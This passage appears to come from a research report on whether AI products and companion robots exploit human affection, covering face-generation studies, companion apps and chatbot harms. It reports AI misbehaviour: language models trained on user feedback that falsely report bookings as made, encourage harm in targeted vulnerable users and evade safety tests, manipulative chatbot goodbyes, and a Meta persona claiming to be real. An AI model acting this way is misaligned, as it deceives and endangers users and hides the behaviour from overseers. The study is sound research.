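The third approach uses brain activity to measure people's responses. The University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder* describes a 2021 study in which Michiel Spapé and colleagues showed hundreds of generated portraits to 30 volunteers wearing scalp electrodes. The volunteers only had to look at the portraits and pay attention to the faces they found attractive. A program learned to recognise the brain activity linked to those faces, and a generator combined the faces' features into a new portrait for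 each person. When the volunteers later judged the new portraits among comparable ones, without knowing which were which, the ones made for them matched their preferences more than 80% of the time.

That is the most direct demonstration that a machine can make a face to suit one person. But the volunteers were looking for attractive faces, so the electrodes may have detected that they had found one rather than the attraction itself. An earlier experiment from the same group makes this more likely. In *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories*, Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2020) used brain signals to steer a face generator while people concentrated on categories such as "old" or "young". These categories need not involve attraction.

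A company could probably learn just as much, for less money, by asking customers to press a button. Brain signals would offer an advantage only if they revealed preferences that people couldn't or wouldn't report. Spapé suggested that the technique might eventually help identify unconscious attitudes, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Does a recipe work in another generator?

Peterson's weights apply only to StyleGAN2's list of numbers. If every generator arranged faces differently, a company that switched to a newer one would have to start again.

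López and Triesch (2026), in *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder*, suggest that it might not. They trained 12 variational autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. They trained three on each of four collections of faces, without any information about attractiveness. They then ran 597 photographs through all 12 networks and used existing ratings of the photographs to find the direction in each network's latent space that went with greater attractiveness.

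To compare these directions, the researchers rotated the 12 spaces until the same photographs were in roughly the same places. The directions then had an average cosine similarity of 0.833, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The rotation explains much of this similarity, because the average was still 0.632 when the researchers shuffled the ratings so that they no longer matched the faces.

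Their other test is more persuasive. Within a single network, the attractiveness direction predicted the ratings of new faces with a correlation of 0.534. When they took the direction from a network trained on a different collection, the correlation fell only to 0.516. So what a designer learns about attractiveness with one model could be useful in another, at least if the models are as similar as these were.

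The main reason for caution is that López and Triesch predicted the ratings of existing photographs. They didn't alter any faces along the borrowed direction and ask people whether the faces had become more attractive. A correlation of 0.516 also accounts for only about 27% of the variation in ratings. All 12 networks had the same design, and they were much simpler than the generators that companies use. Finally, a result about attractiveness may not apply to trust or tenderness.

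A company might not need to transfer the direction to a new model. The ratings apply to the pictures rather than the generator, so it could run the same pictures through its new model and fit the weights again. Peterson and colleagues have a related patent, but they also put their face pictures and ratings online, arguing that this would help others develop ways to detect altered faces. Because the data are public, limiting access to one generator would do little to stop a determined company.

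Robots are a harder case because weights based on human faces might not suit the cartoonish designs that people find cute. A company would need ratings of many robot designs. Perugia's collection of 251 would be a start, but Peterson's predictions were still improving for nearly every attribute as the number of faces approached 1,000.

### From ratings to money

These searches all optimize for a high rating or something close to it. A company would rather know which face makes people pay, and in principle it could use the same mathematics to find out. Todorov and colleagues note that researchers could replace the ratings with any response they can measure reliably, including whether people approach.

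In *Smiles in Profiles* (2022), Susan Athey and colleagues studied lending decisions on an online marketplace for small loans. The marketplace's records suggested that borrowers' choices about their photographs, such as whether to smile, affect how much lenders want to fund them. But borrowers who smile may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the researchers used a GAN to create profile pictures that differed in one feature and tested them in a randomised online survey. The survey supported the same conclusion.

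Choosing between borrowers is closer to real behaviour than rating their trustworthiness, although choosing in a survey is easier than lending one's own savings. Athey's team also decided in advance which features to alter. They tested whether a smile helps, which is much simpler than searching for the face that raises the most money.

Companies usually answer such questions with an A/B test, in which they show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups and compare what people do. Suppose a charity's website has an AI presenter, and 5.0% of visitors donate. The charity wants to know whether a retouched face would raise this to 5.5%. If it accepts the usual 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% "power"), the number of visitors it needs for each face is about

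(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.055 × 0.945) ÷ (0.055 − 0.05)² ≈ 31,000

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference the charity hopes to find. Because of that square, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of visitors needed. Detecting a rise to 5.25% would take about 122,000 visitors per face.

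The effects are also likely to be small. In Rezlescu's trust game, people who knew how a partner had behaved before gave only 6% more to trustworthy-looking faces, even though those faces came from the extreme end of the scale. If a face increased the number of donors by 6%, the share of the charity's visitors who donate would rise from 5.0% to 5.3%, and the charity would need about 85,000 visitors per face to detect the difference. The subtle changes that Peterson and colleagues tested might have an even smaller effect.

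This is why companies can't let donations guide the whole search. A rating from 1 to 100 gives information about every face a person sees, whereas 95 out of 100 visitors donate nothing whichever face they see. A customer also can't donate, or cancel a subscription, 25 times in a row to help a program find her favourite face. With a million visitors, the charity could show about 32 faces to 31,000 people each, far fewer faces than a generator can make. A sensible company would use ratings to choose a few candidates and save the A/B test for those.

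It would also have to account for chance. If the charity compared 40 new faces with the original and none of them made any difference, about one would still appear to raise donations. Using that face wouldn't harm the charity, but the result wouldn't be evidence that the face persuades anyone.

### The missing experiment

None of these researchers searched for the machine face that people feel most affection for and then measured whether people lost anything because of that affection. Peterson's team measured only ratings, da Costa's looked for a resemblance, and Spapé's looked for attractive portraits. Horstmann's participants responded to a robot's plea, but the researchers wrote the plea themselves, and participants lost nothing by leaving the robot on.

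A suitable experiment could use a companion robot whose face is easy to change. One group of people would rate how much each version of the face made them want to look after the robot, and the researchers would use those ratings to design a new face. Other people would then live with the robot for a month and decide whether to renew its subscription with their own money. Some would get a robot with the original face and some would get the new one. A third group would get a face altered just as much, but in a way unrelated to the ratings, to check whether any new design would sell better. The researchers would also need to ask how people felt about the robot, and whether those who renewed were still glad later that they had.

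The smaller the tuned face's effect, the more people the experiment would need. If 20% of owners renewed with the original face and 30% with the tuned one, about 290 people per version would be enough, which a well-funded laboratory could manage. If the tuned face raised renewals only to 21%, the experiment would need roughly 26,000 people per version. That many robots would be far beyond a university's budget, but a company with a popular companion app could run the same comparison on its existing customers.

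## Could a system learn to do this without being told to?

A company that ran that comparison would know what it was looking for. But a cue can also become more effective without anyone intending it, if people respond better to some versions than to others and those versions get copied. The best-studied examples are animals.

### Calls and purrs

A young cuckoo pushes its host's eggs or chicks out of the nest, so it has its foster parents to itself. It needs as much food as a whole brood but has only one mouth to show them. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, investigated how it gets reed warblers to bring so much. The warblers did not bring enough food to a single blackbird or song thrush chick, which is also large, so size alone doesn't explain it. According to Times Higher Education, a blackbird chick on its own received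 one chick's share. When the researchers played a recording of a cuckoo chick beside it, the warblers brought enough for a whole brood. The cuckoo's rapid "si-si-si" apparently sounds to them like several hungry chicks.

This experiment is more complete than most of those on people because the researchers changed one cue and measured what the carers gave, rather than asking how they felt about it.

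Ordinary chicks could presumably exaggerate their begging too, but a chick that takes more than it needs may deprive its own siblings. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) explains that a parasitic chick loses little this way because it isn't related to any host chicks in the nest. Similarly, a company that sells a robot once may have less reason to hold back than one that needs its customers to stay solvent and satisfied for years. Exaggeration also has a limit. In the same study, the exaggerated calls reduced parental care in a host that cuckoos seldom use.

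Some of this begging develops within a single chick's lifetime. Cuckoos raised by dunnocks call differently from cuckoos raised by reed warblers. In *A host-race difference in begging calls of nestling cuckoos*, Madden and Davies (2006) moved chicks between nests and found that the difference comes from experience and is not genetically fixed. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes an even clearer case in Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, whose chicks normally sound like the young of their usual host, the fairy-wren. When researchers moved newly hatched chicks to thornbill nests, the chicks' calls changed over the following days until they closely resembled those of young thornbills.

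The chick may keep whichever calls bring food. If so, it learns roughly as a program does when training rewards it for pleasing users, and it ends up with a different cue for a different audience without understanding the cue or the audience.

Cats may have learned something similar in people's homes. Karen McComb, a behavioural ecologist at the University of Sussex, noticed that her cat woke her with an unusually insistent purr. Discover's *Your Cat Controls You With an Un-Ignorable Purr* describes how her team had ten owners record their cats purring when hungry and when relaxed. Fifty people, many of whom had no cat, rated the purrs with a stronger high-pitched cry as more urgent. When the researchers removed only the cry, the purrs sounded less urgent.

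McComb's team suggested the cry exploits mammals' sensitivity to the sounds of their young. The headline of Scientific American's *Manipulative meow* says that cats learn the sound. This is plausible, since a cat quickly finds out what gets it fed, but the listeners only rated recordings, and nobody measured whether the cry got a cat fed sooner. McComb also thought owners probably tolerate the purr more readily than loud meowing, which may get a cat thrown out of the bedroom. A cue that people tolerate every morning may therefore last longer than one that works better but annoys them.

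### Puppy-dog eyes

Dogs seem to be the closest parallel to the robot with widening eyes. They can raise the inner end of the eyebrow, which makes the eye look larger and the face more like a puppy's. Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013), in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, tested whether this helps a dog find a home. ("Paedomorphic" means resembling the young.) They filmed dogs at four British shelters for two minutes each while a stranger stood at the kennel, then recorded how many days passed before someone adopted each dog.

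The 27 dogs in the analysis left sooner if they raised their brows more often. On the fitted curve, a dog that raised its brows five times in two minutes would wait about 50 days, compared with about 35 days for ten times and about 28 for fifteen. Dogs that wagged their tails more waited longer, although most people take wagging as a sign of friendliness.

Adopting a dog means years of feeding and vet's bills, so it is a far more demanding test than a cuteness rating. But the study is small, and the researchers didn't control which dogs raised their brows. They also tested eleven behaviours and the dogs' ages, and with that many tests one or two may appear to matter by chance. Waller and colleagues acknowledge that none of their results would survive the usual correction for multiple tests. Even if the link is real, adopters may have responded to apparent sadness, since people raise the same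 part of the brow when they are sad, or to the extra white of the eye.

Six years later, the same group offered an explanation of how dogs came to do this. For *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019) dissected the heads of six dogs and four grey wolves. The dogs generally had a separate muscle that raises the inner brow, but the wolves had only a few fibres or a small tendon in its place. In two minutes of filming, a typical dog raised its brows ten times and a typical wolf twice. The researchers proposed that people had, perhaps unconsciously, taken better care of dogs that made the expression, and that this had produced the muscle over some 33,000 years.

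The muscle is probably much older than domestic dogs. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do ‘puppy dog eyes’ too*, dissected ten coyotes and found the muscle well developed, although people never bred coyotes for their expressions. African wild dogs, tigers, camels and horses have it too. Cunningham and colleagues think that the common ancestor of these animals had the muscle and that grey wolves lost it. They also cite an experiment in which dogs raised their brows more when a machine gave them food than when a person did. Nearly all the movements happened as the dogs moved their eyes, so the expression may be largely a side effect of looking around.

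None of this contradicts the shelter result, because people can favour an expression that evolved for some other reason. But it shows how easily researchers can mistake a feature's effect on people for the reason it exists. They could make the same mistake about a chatbot whose sad goodbyes keep people talking, since it may have learned them from novels in its training data.

### Why teddy bears grew foreheads

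Teddy bears don't reproduce, but people changed their appearance considerably within a few decades. *The Evolution of the Teddy Bear* (Hinde and Barden, 1985) reports measurements from photographs of bears in an exhibition at the Cambridge Folk Museum. The oldest bear, from 1903, had a low forehead and a long snout. Later bears tended to have higher foreheads and shorter snouts, although the snouts had stopped shrinking by the 1930s.

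Their explanation was that bears that sell well one year fill more of the shelf the next, so customers' preferences gradually reshape the bear. They added two qualifications. Makers know what sells, so new designs tend to lean towards what customers already favour instead of varying at random. Fashion can also create a preference as well as respond to one.

In *Did Teddy Bears Culturally Evolve to Be Cuter?*, Borredon, Bulamac and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 250 bears made by eight manufacturers between the 1900s and the 1980s. They had published their plan in advance. Foreheads did get higher over time, but the relationship was less than half as strong as in the original study. Eyes did not get larger, and heads did not get rounder. The heads may already have been as round as anyone wanted. The sample may also be misleading, because the bears that survive to be photographed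 are the ones people chose to keep.

The preference also doesn't seem to come from the toys' youngest users. Morris, Reddy and Bunting (1995), in *The survival of the cutest*, found that 6- and 8-year-olds preferred bears with babyish features but 4-year-olds did not, and concluded that young children were not driving the change. This suggests that the adults who buy the bears were driving it, although the study tested only children. If so, the same could happen with companion robots bought for a child or an elderly parent. Sales would then favour whatever appeals to the buyer, even if the person who lives with the robot would prefer something else.

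A cue can spread as it did among the cuckoos and the bears only if it varies, carers or customers respond more to some versions than others, and those versions become more common. A software company that automatically keeps its best-performing version meets all three conditions, and it can complete in a week a round of selection that took toymakers a season. But the examples don't show that the cue will keep growing, since the bears' eyes didn't. Nor do they show that anyone has to lose by it, since a child is no worse off with a high-browed bear than with a long-nosed one.

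### The same robot with two faces

When a machine learns from people's approval, that approval needs to reflect how well the machine works. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) ran a small pilot study at the Georgia Institute of Technology, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, to test whether a cute face distorts that approval.

The researchers attached an iPad to a robot with a mechanical arm and displayed one of two faces on it, each made up only of a pair of eyes. The cute face had large eyes, with highlights, placed in the middle of the screen so that the forehead looked bigger. The plain face had smaller eyes, higher on the screen. Fourteen people watched recordings of the robot trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. They saw four clips with each face, two in which the robot succeeded or came close and two in which it clearly failed. As they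 watched, they pressed "p" for positive feedback and "n" for negative, as often as they liked.

The eyes made the robot cuter, with average ratings of 4.0 out of 5 for the cute face and 2.8 for the plain one. On average, the cute robot received 2.65 positive responses for every negative one, and the plain robot received 1.71. Some people encouraged the robot as it worked, and one said it "is trying his best".

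The difference in feedback is only suggestive. If the face had no effect, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would turn up about 6% of the time (p = 0.061), or about 12% if gaps in either direction counted. The gripper also broke on the second day, and people tended to rate whichever robot they saw first higher overall. But the result fits earlier research in which people were too generous to learning machines. Eggers and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trained a program to play *Tetris*, and 17% of them kept praising it although it played terribly.

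A ratio of 2.65 to 1 means about 73% of the responses were positive (2.65 ÷ 3.65), and 1.71 to 1 means about 63%. These percentages are rough because a few very generous people can raise an average ratio, so the true gap may be smaller. If they are accurate, they illustrate what could go wrong if a program could choose its own face and learned only from approval.

Suppose people approve of 85% of the plain robot's successes and 41% of its failures. If it succeeds half the time, its overall approval is 63%. Now suppose the cute face adds ten percentage points to both figures, making them 95% and 51%. A cute robot that also succeeds half the time gets 73%. More worryingly, a cute robot that succeeds only 30% of the time gets

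0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 51% ≈ 64%

This is slightly better than the plain robot's score. A program that could have either the cute face or the better technique would choose the face, leaving its owner with a robot that drops things more often. The result depends on the 85% and 41%, which are invented. If people were stricter about failures, the cute face would make up for fewer of them.

Generous feedback can also spoil the learning itself. A program that tries to collect as much praise as possible may find that it can go round in a circle for ever, earning a little more praise than criticism on each lap, and never finish the job. Eggers and colleagues tried this in a simple computer game in which a robot has to reach a treasure chest. With two-thirds of the feedback positive, the standard learning program never scored better than −18. (They also tried a version that corrects for over-generous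 users.)

No robot learned anything in the pilot. The clips were recordings, the researchers chose the faces, and the participants knew their feedback wouldn't change what the robot did.

### Learning from a thumbs up

In experiments, language models have learned to manipulate simulated users without being instructed to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to simulated users and collected a thumbs up or thumbs down for especially good or bad conversations. They then adjusted the model towards the replies that earned a thumbs up and repeated the process.

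In one setting, the model acted as a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to be annoyed when the assistant mentioned it. Over several rounds of training, the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a third, users described a destructive urge to a chatbot therapist, which learned to encourage them because they rewarded it for doing so.

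Realistically, not everyone would reward such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share of vulnerable users in the therapy setting. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users from what they told it about themselves, and gave everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable and approve only of harmful replies, while the other 98% approve only of good ones. A model that always gives good replies gets 98% approval. A model that can tell the two groups apart, and gives each the replies it approves of, gets 100%. Training pushes towards the second model even though the gain is only two percentage points. A company watching its satisfaction figures would see a slight improvement and have no reason to worry.

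This is the most important result for the pleading robot. If most owners found the plea irritating, an ordinary A/B test would rule it out, but a system that adapts to each owner could drop it for them and keep it for the few who respond. In Horstmann's experiment, far more than 2% of people gave in to the robot's plea. Williams and colleagues also point out that users reveal a good deal about themselves as they talk, so a model can tailor its tricks to them. It generally has no information about the paid raters whom companies also use to score its replies, so from them it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

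Two remedies did not work well. The model in the therapy setting still learned to encourage harm when the researchers mixed in ordinary safety examples, even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data. When they used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but did more to steer people away from making one. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, and none at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable, because the behaviour appeared only with certain people, whom the tests didn't include.

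The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. Other language models produced the feedback, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The experiment therefore shows that a model will learn to exploit a weakness in its feedback, but not how often human feedback has one. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of people to give feedback with such a weakness, which is hard to dispute. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, from about the same time, in which models trained on human approval became better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right.

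The models are also old and small by current standards. Williams and colleagues got similar results with the larger Gemma-2 models, and they expected better training methods to make the manipulation more effective. They couldn't show this for long conversations, however, because training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than training over one or two. A companion robot's relationship with its owner lasts for thousands of steps, so the experiment provides the least evidence about the conversations that most resemble it.

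A milder case affected real users in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people excessively. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, and that together the changes had weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. The episode shows that a large company can make a model more ingratiating by accident. It doesn't show that the model singled out vulnerable people, and because OpenAI made several changes at once, outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

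### What a system would need

GPT-4o flattered people with words. To learn an endearing face or voice in the same way, a system would need enough control over that face or voice to try different versions. Its training would have to reward it for how people react, and it would need enough reactions to tell which versions work and which only did well by chance.

The last requirement is probably the easiest to meet. If a cute face really raised approval from 63% to 73%, about 375 ratings per face would be enough to detect the difference, according to the formula used earlier for the charity's website. If 10,000 robot owners each gave one rating a day, a company would collect these ratings in about two hours. A system that learned only from cancellations would take far longer, because they are much rarer than ratings. A single robot that learned only from its own household might never collect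 enough data unless the effect on that household was very large.

Chatbots that learn from users' ratings meet the second and third requirements. Williams and colleagues cite several accounts of companies that retrain their models on conversations with users. Such a chatbot controls its wording and could learn to sound hurt or lonely, but it can't change its picture unless its maker allows it to. A model that generates its own speech can also add a tremble to its voice or raise its pitch. If its maker rewarded it for longer calls, it could learn that a small voice keeps people talking. Outsiders can't tell whether any maker rewards a model this way.

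For companion robots, the first requirement is the difficult one. The Kata robot's eyes are on screens, so its software could in principle draw them in any way. A robot that can only choose from a few expressions drawn by an animator, however, can learn when to look sad but can't invent a sadder face. Learning the timing might be enough, since it could matter more than the details of the expression. When Sharp's staff redesigned Poketomo after customer feedback, they did much the same thing as the toymakers did with their bears.

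Recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that people see, come closest to meeting all three. They already learn continuously from what people click on. If one could choose among thousands of generated presenters, it would probably settle on the faces that hold people's attention, and might settle on different faces for different people. Neither experiment above tested this, because the Georgia Tech robot couldn't choose its face and Williams's models didn't have one.

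### When a system works it out in advance

A capable agent might not need to learn from people's reactions, because it could predict them. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this by having a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. With vulnerable users, the model sometimes described manipulating or deceiving them, and it nearly always justified this as being for their own good. In rare cases, it described a harmful aim without that justification.

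This looks like planning, but the notes are weak evidence of it, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces its answer. The researchers had trained the model without any written reasoning, so the training had probably shaped the behaviour first and the model then justified it in the notes. They compared this to people who find elaborate reasons for what they already want to do.

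In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a person. An agent that also had an image generator could give a false identity a face. If it already had access to the research on which faces people trust, it wouldn't need 375 ratings to choose one.

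## Where are such designs in use, and what harm has been recorded?

Companies have already given many AI products appealing faces, bodies and voices, though an AI agent that chooses its own face is still a worry for the future. Most of these companies say what they hope the design will do, but it is much harder to find out what it actually does.

### Animated companions

Ani is an animated, anime-style girl in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Anime faces tend to fit the baby schema, but Ani also wears a corset and flirts, so tenderness is probably not the main feeling that keeps users interested.

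In August 2025 Musk wrote that AI would "one-shot the human limbic system" (roughly, overwhelm people's emotions at the first attempt), although he also predicted that it would raise the birth rate. The Russian site vc.ru's *Возможность создания сексуализированного контента в Grok была частью стратегии* summarises what people inside xAI told the Washington Post. They said that Musk repeatedly proposed measuring how long users spent talking to the chatbot, and that xAI launched the character Ani as part of its effort to raise engagement and tuned it to hold users with emotional and sexual cues. Ferra.ru's *Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Musk personally oversaw Ani's creation and that xAI required female employees to provide their faces and voices as training data.

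If these second-hand accounts are right, xAI almost certainly designed Ani to keep people talking. It is less clear whether Ani succeeded. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini*, cited estimates that Grok's share of daily US chatbot-app users rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in the year to January 2026, and that 82% of its weekly users were male. But downloads also surged when news broke that Grok would undress people in photographs. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, reported that sexual and other adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. That figure covers all of Grok, so it doesn't show how many people use Ani or whether they would leave if the character looked different.

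Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz let users create characters, and PolyBuzz alone advertises more than 20 million of them. If these apps promote the characters that people talk to most, appealing ones will spread much as teddy bears with high foreheads did. The companies earn money from some mix of advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so they generally benefit when people spend longer on the apps.

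However, people can become attached to an AI without a face. Kantrowitz also described a wave of grief in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which had no face. One user wrote that people would look back on the decision as "a criminal offense".

### Mascots, robot pets and talking toys

Microsoft's Mico is a much milder design. It is a floating blob with a simple face that changes colour and expression as people talk to it. When Microsoft added Mico to its Copilot assistant in October 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that the company was not chasing engagement or screen time. Users can switch Mico off and still use Copilot. Microsoft could support Suleyman's claim by publishing how long people talk to Copilot with and without the face.

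Casio's Moflin is a furry, hand-sized robot with two small eyes. It can't speak, but it wriggles and coos, and Casio says it develops a personality and grows attached to its owner over about 50 days. This claim may affect owners as much as the fur does, since it is harder to put away a robot that is supposed to miss you. Casio reported selling more than 7,000 in the first few months after its Japanese launch in November 2024. Unlike the Kata robot, Moflin doesn't need a paid plan to keep working, so Casio has less to gain from owners who can't bring themselves to give it up.

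AI toys put a chatbot inside a product that children already hug. Curio has promoted its soft AI toys as an alternative to screens. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several AI toys. Some acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to go, which is close to the pleading robot's behaviour. A teddy bear called Kumma, made by FoloToy, told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sex in detail. FoloToy then suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models.

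The most serious faults were in what the toys said, and a plain plastic box could have given the same answers. The bear's appearance may have increased the risk, since a parent is more likely to leave a child alone with a teddy bear than with a chatbot on a laptop. But the testers were adults, so the results don't show how children would respond to a toy that discouraged them from leaving.

### A warm voice for a month

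In May 2024 OpenAI published the qualities it had looked for when choosing ChatGPT's voices, including "an approachable voice that inspires trust" and one that was warm and engaging. A company might want these qualities because an unpleasant voice is tiring to listen to, but a warm voice might also make people lonelier or more dependent.

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). Within each group, some people had personal conversations, some had non-personal ones and the rest could talk about anything. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

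The results for the three modes were:

- **Text:** no significant difference from either voice on any of the four measures.
- **Neutral voice:** no significant difference from text or the engaging voice.
- **Engaging voice:** no significant difference from text or the neutral voice, including on loneliness and dependence.

An earlier version of the paper reported that voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank with heavy use, especially with the neutral voice. People still cite that version, but the claim no longer appears in the current abstract.

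If the groups were equal in size, each mode had about 327 people, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The warm voice therefore probably had no large effect over four weeks. It could still have a small effect, an effect that takes a year to appear, or an effect only on people who choose such a voice themselves.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Those who trusted it more or felt more drawn to it as company were also more dependent on it and reported more problematic use. These are correlations, and lonely people have more reason than most to talk to a chatbot. They suggest that attachment and dependence go together, but the trial provides no evidence that the engaging voice caused either.

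Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with a comparison group. For 28 days, half of 12,365 French adults had personal typed conversations with chatbots while the rest carried on as usual. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but compared with the others they became lonelier and less satisfied with life, ate more meals alone, and spent less time with friends and family. With more than 6,000 people in each group, the experiment could detect very small differences, so the harm to a typical person may have been slight.

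Smaller trials have found neither harm nor much benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on 296 first-year students who spent two weeks either texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

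None of these trials tested the effect of giving the AI a face. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes a tool that adds an avatar to a commercial voice AI without changing the voice or the replies. A researcher could use it to repeat the four-week trial with the avatar as the only difference between groups.

### Please don't leave

The robot pleads when its owner tries to leave, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* is the most thorough study of that moment. Julian De Freitas and colleagues first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell. The share rose above half in some of the longest conversations, so a chatbot that responds to goodbyes will mostly be speaking to its more engaged users.

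The share of manipulative replies to the simulated users' goodbyes varied a great deal between apps:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's overall figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it would lower the figure to about 31%. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave politely, but it differs from the other apps in many ways, so its result doesn't prove that the profit motive explains theirs.

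De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work on people. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, an AI companion the researchers had built. Each participant said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

After a polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. The most effective reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," kept people for 98 seconds, only 82 seconds longer, and drew 3.6 messages. The largest reported increase was 14-fold, which is dramatic mainly because people who got a polite farewell sent almost nothing.

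The reply most like the robot's plea was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" People who received it stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages on average, the smallest effect of the five tactics. One participant answered, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the tactics' effects. Curiosity explained why people stayed to hear "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages, which people sent to tell Jessie off.

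This is some evidence against the idea that companion apps exploit affection, since the appeal to affection was the least effective. But people don't grow very fond of a chatbot in 15 minutes, and a plea from one they had used for two years might have much more effect. Politeness did seem to matter even in that short time. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found polite replies in 42.8% of them, including about half of those that followed the plea. Three-quarters of these people also repeated that they were leaving. That fits Nass and Moon's view that such politeness is a habit.

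The tactics may also harm a company more than they help it. In a final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, and needy or coercive language had the worst effect. A company that measured only the length of each conversation would not detect these reactions.

All of this evidence concerns words. The experiment didn't vary Jessie's face or voice, so it can't show whether wide eyes or a trembling voice would have made the plea more effective. Participants also had no subscription to cancel and lost only a little time, for which the researchers later paid them.

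### "Big sis Billie"

One of the best-documented deaths linked to an AI companion is that of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey. Horwitz (2025) reported in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that in March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit a woman he had met online, who was in fact "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona on Facebook Messenger. Hurrying for a train in the dark, he fell and injured his head and neck, and he died three days later.

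Appearance had some part in this. Billie's profile picture was a stylised image of an attractive young woman with dark hair. It appeared beside the blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic, with "AI" underneath in smaller type. Without a picture, Bue might have found it harder to imagine someone waiting for him. But it was a single still image, and it evidently hadn't convinced him, because he repeatedly asked whether she was real.

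The chatbot, Billie, told Bue, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It suggested meeting in person and gave him an address and a door code. Bue's daughter, Julie, thought he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. A notice at the top of the conversation identified the messages as AI-generated, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen.

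The chatbot's persona also invited trust. Billie introduced herself as "your older sister and confidante", and Bue at first addressed her as a sister. The chatbot turned the conversation romantic without his asking. Months later it did the same with a Reuters reporter, so Bue's confused messages weren't the only cause.

He was vulnerable. He had had a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and was waiting for a dementia screening. Facebook was his main social outlet apart from his wife and children. An address as generic as 123 Main Street would have made most people suspicious, and his wife and daughter both tried to talk him out of going.

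It is also hard to see what Meta gained from Bue, since the whole conversation ran to about a thousand words and can't have been worth much in advertising. If Meta gained anything, it was from its chatbot policy rather than from this user. Current and former employees told Reuters that the policy reflected an emphasis on engagement, and that Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta declined to comment on Bue's death.

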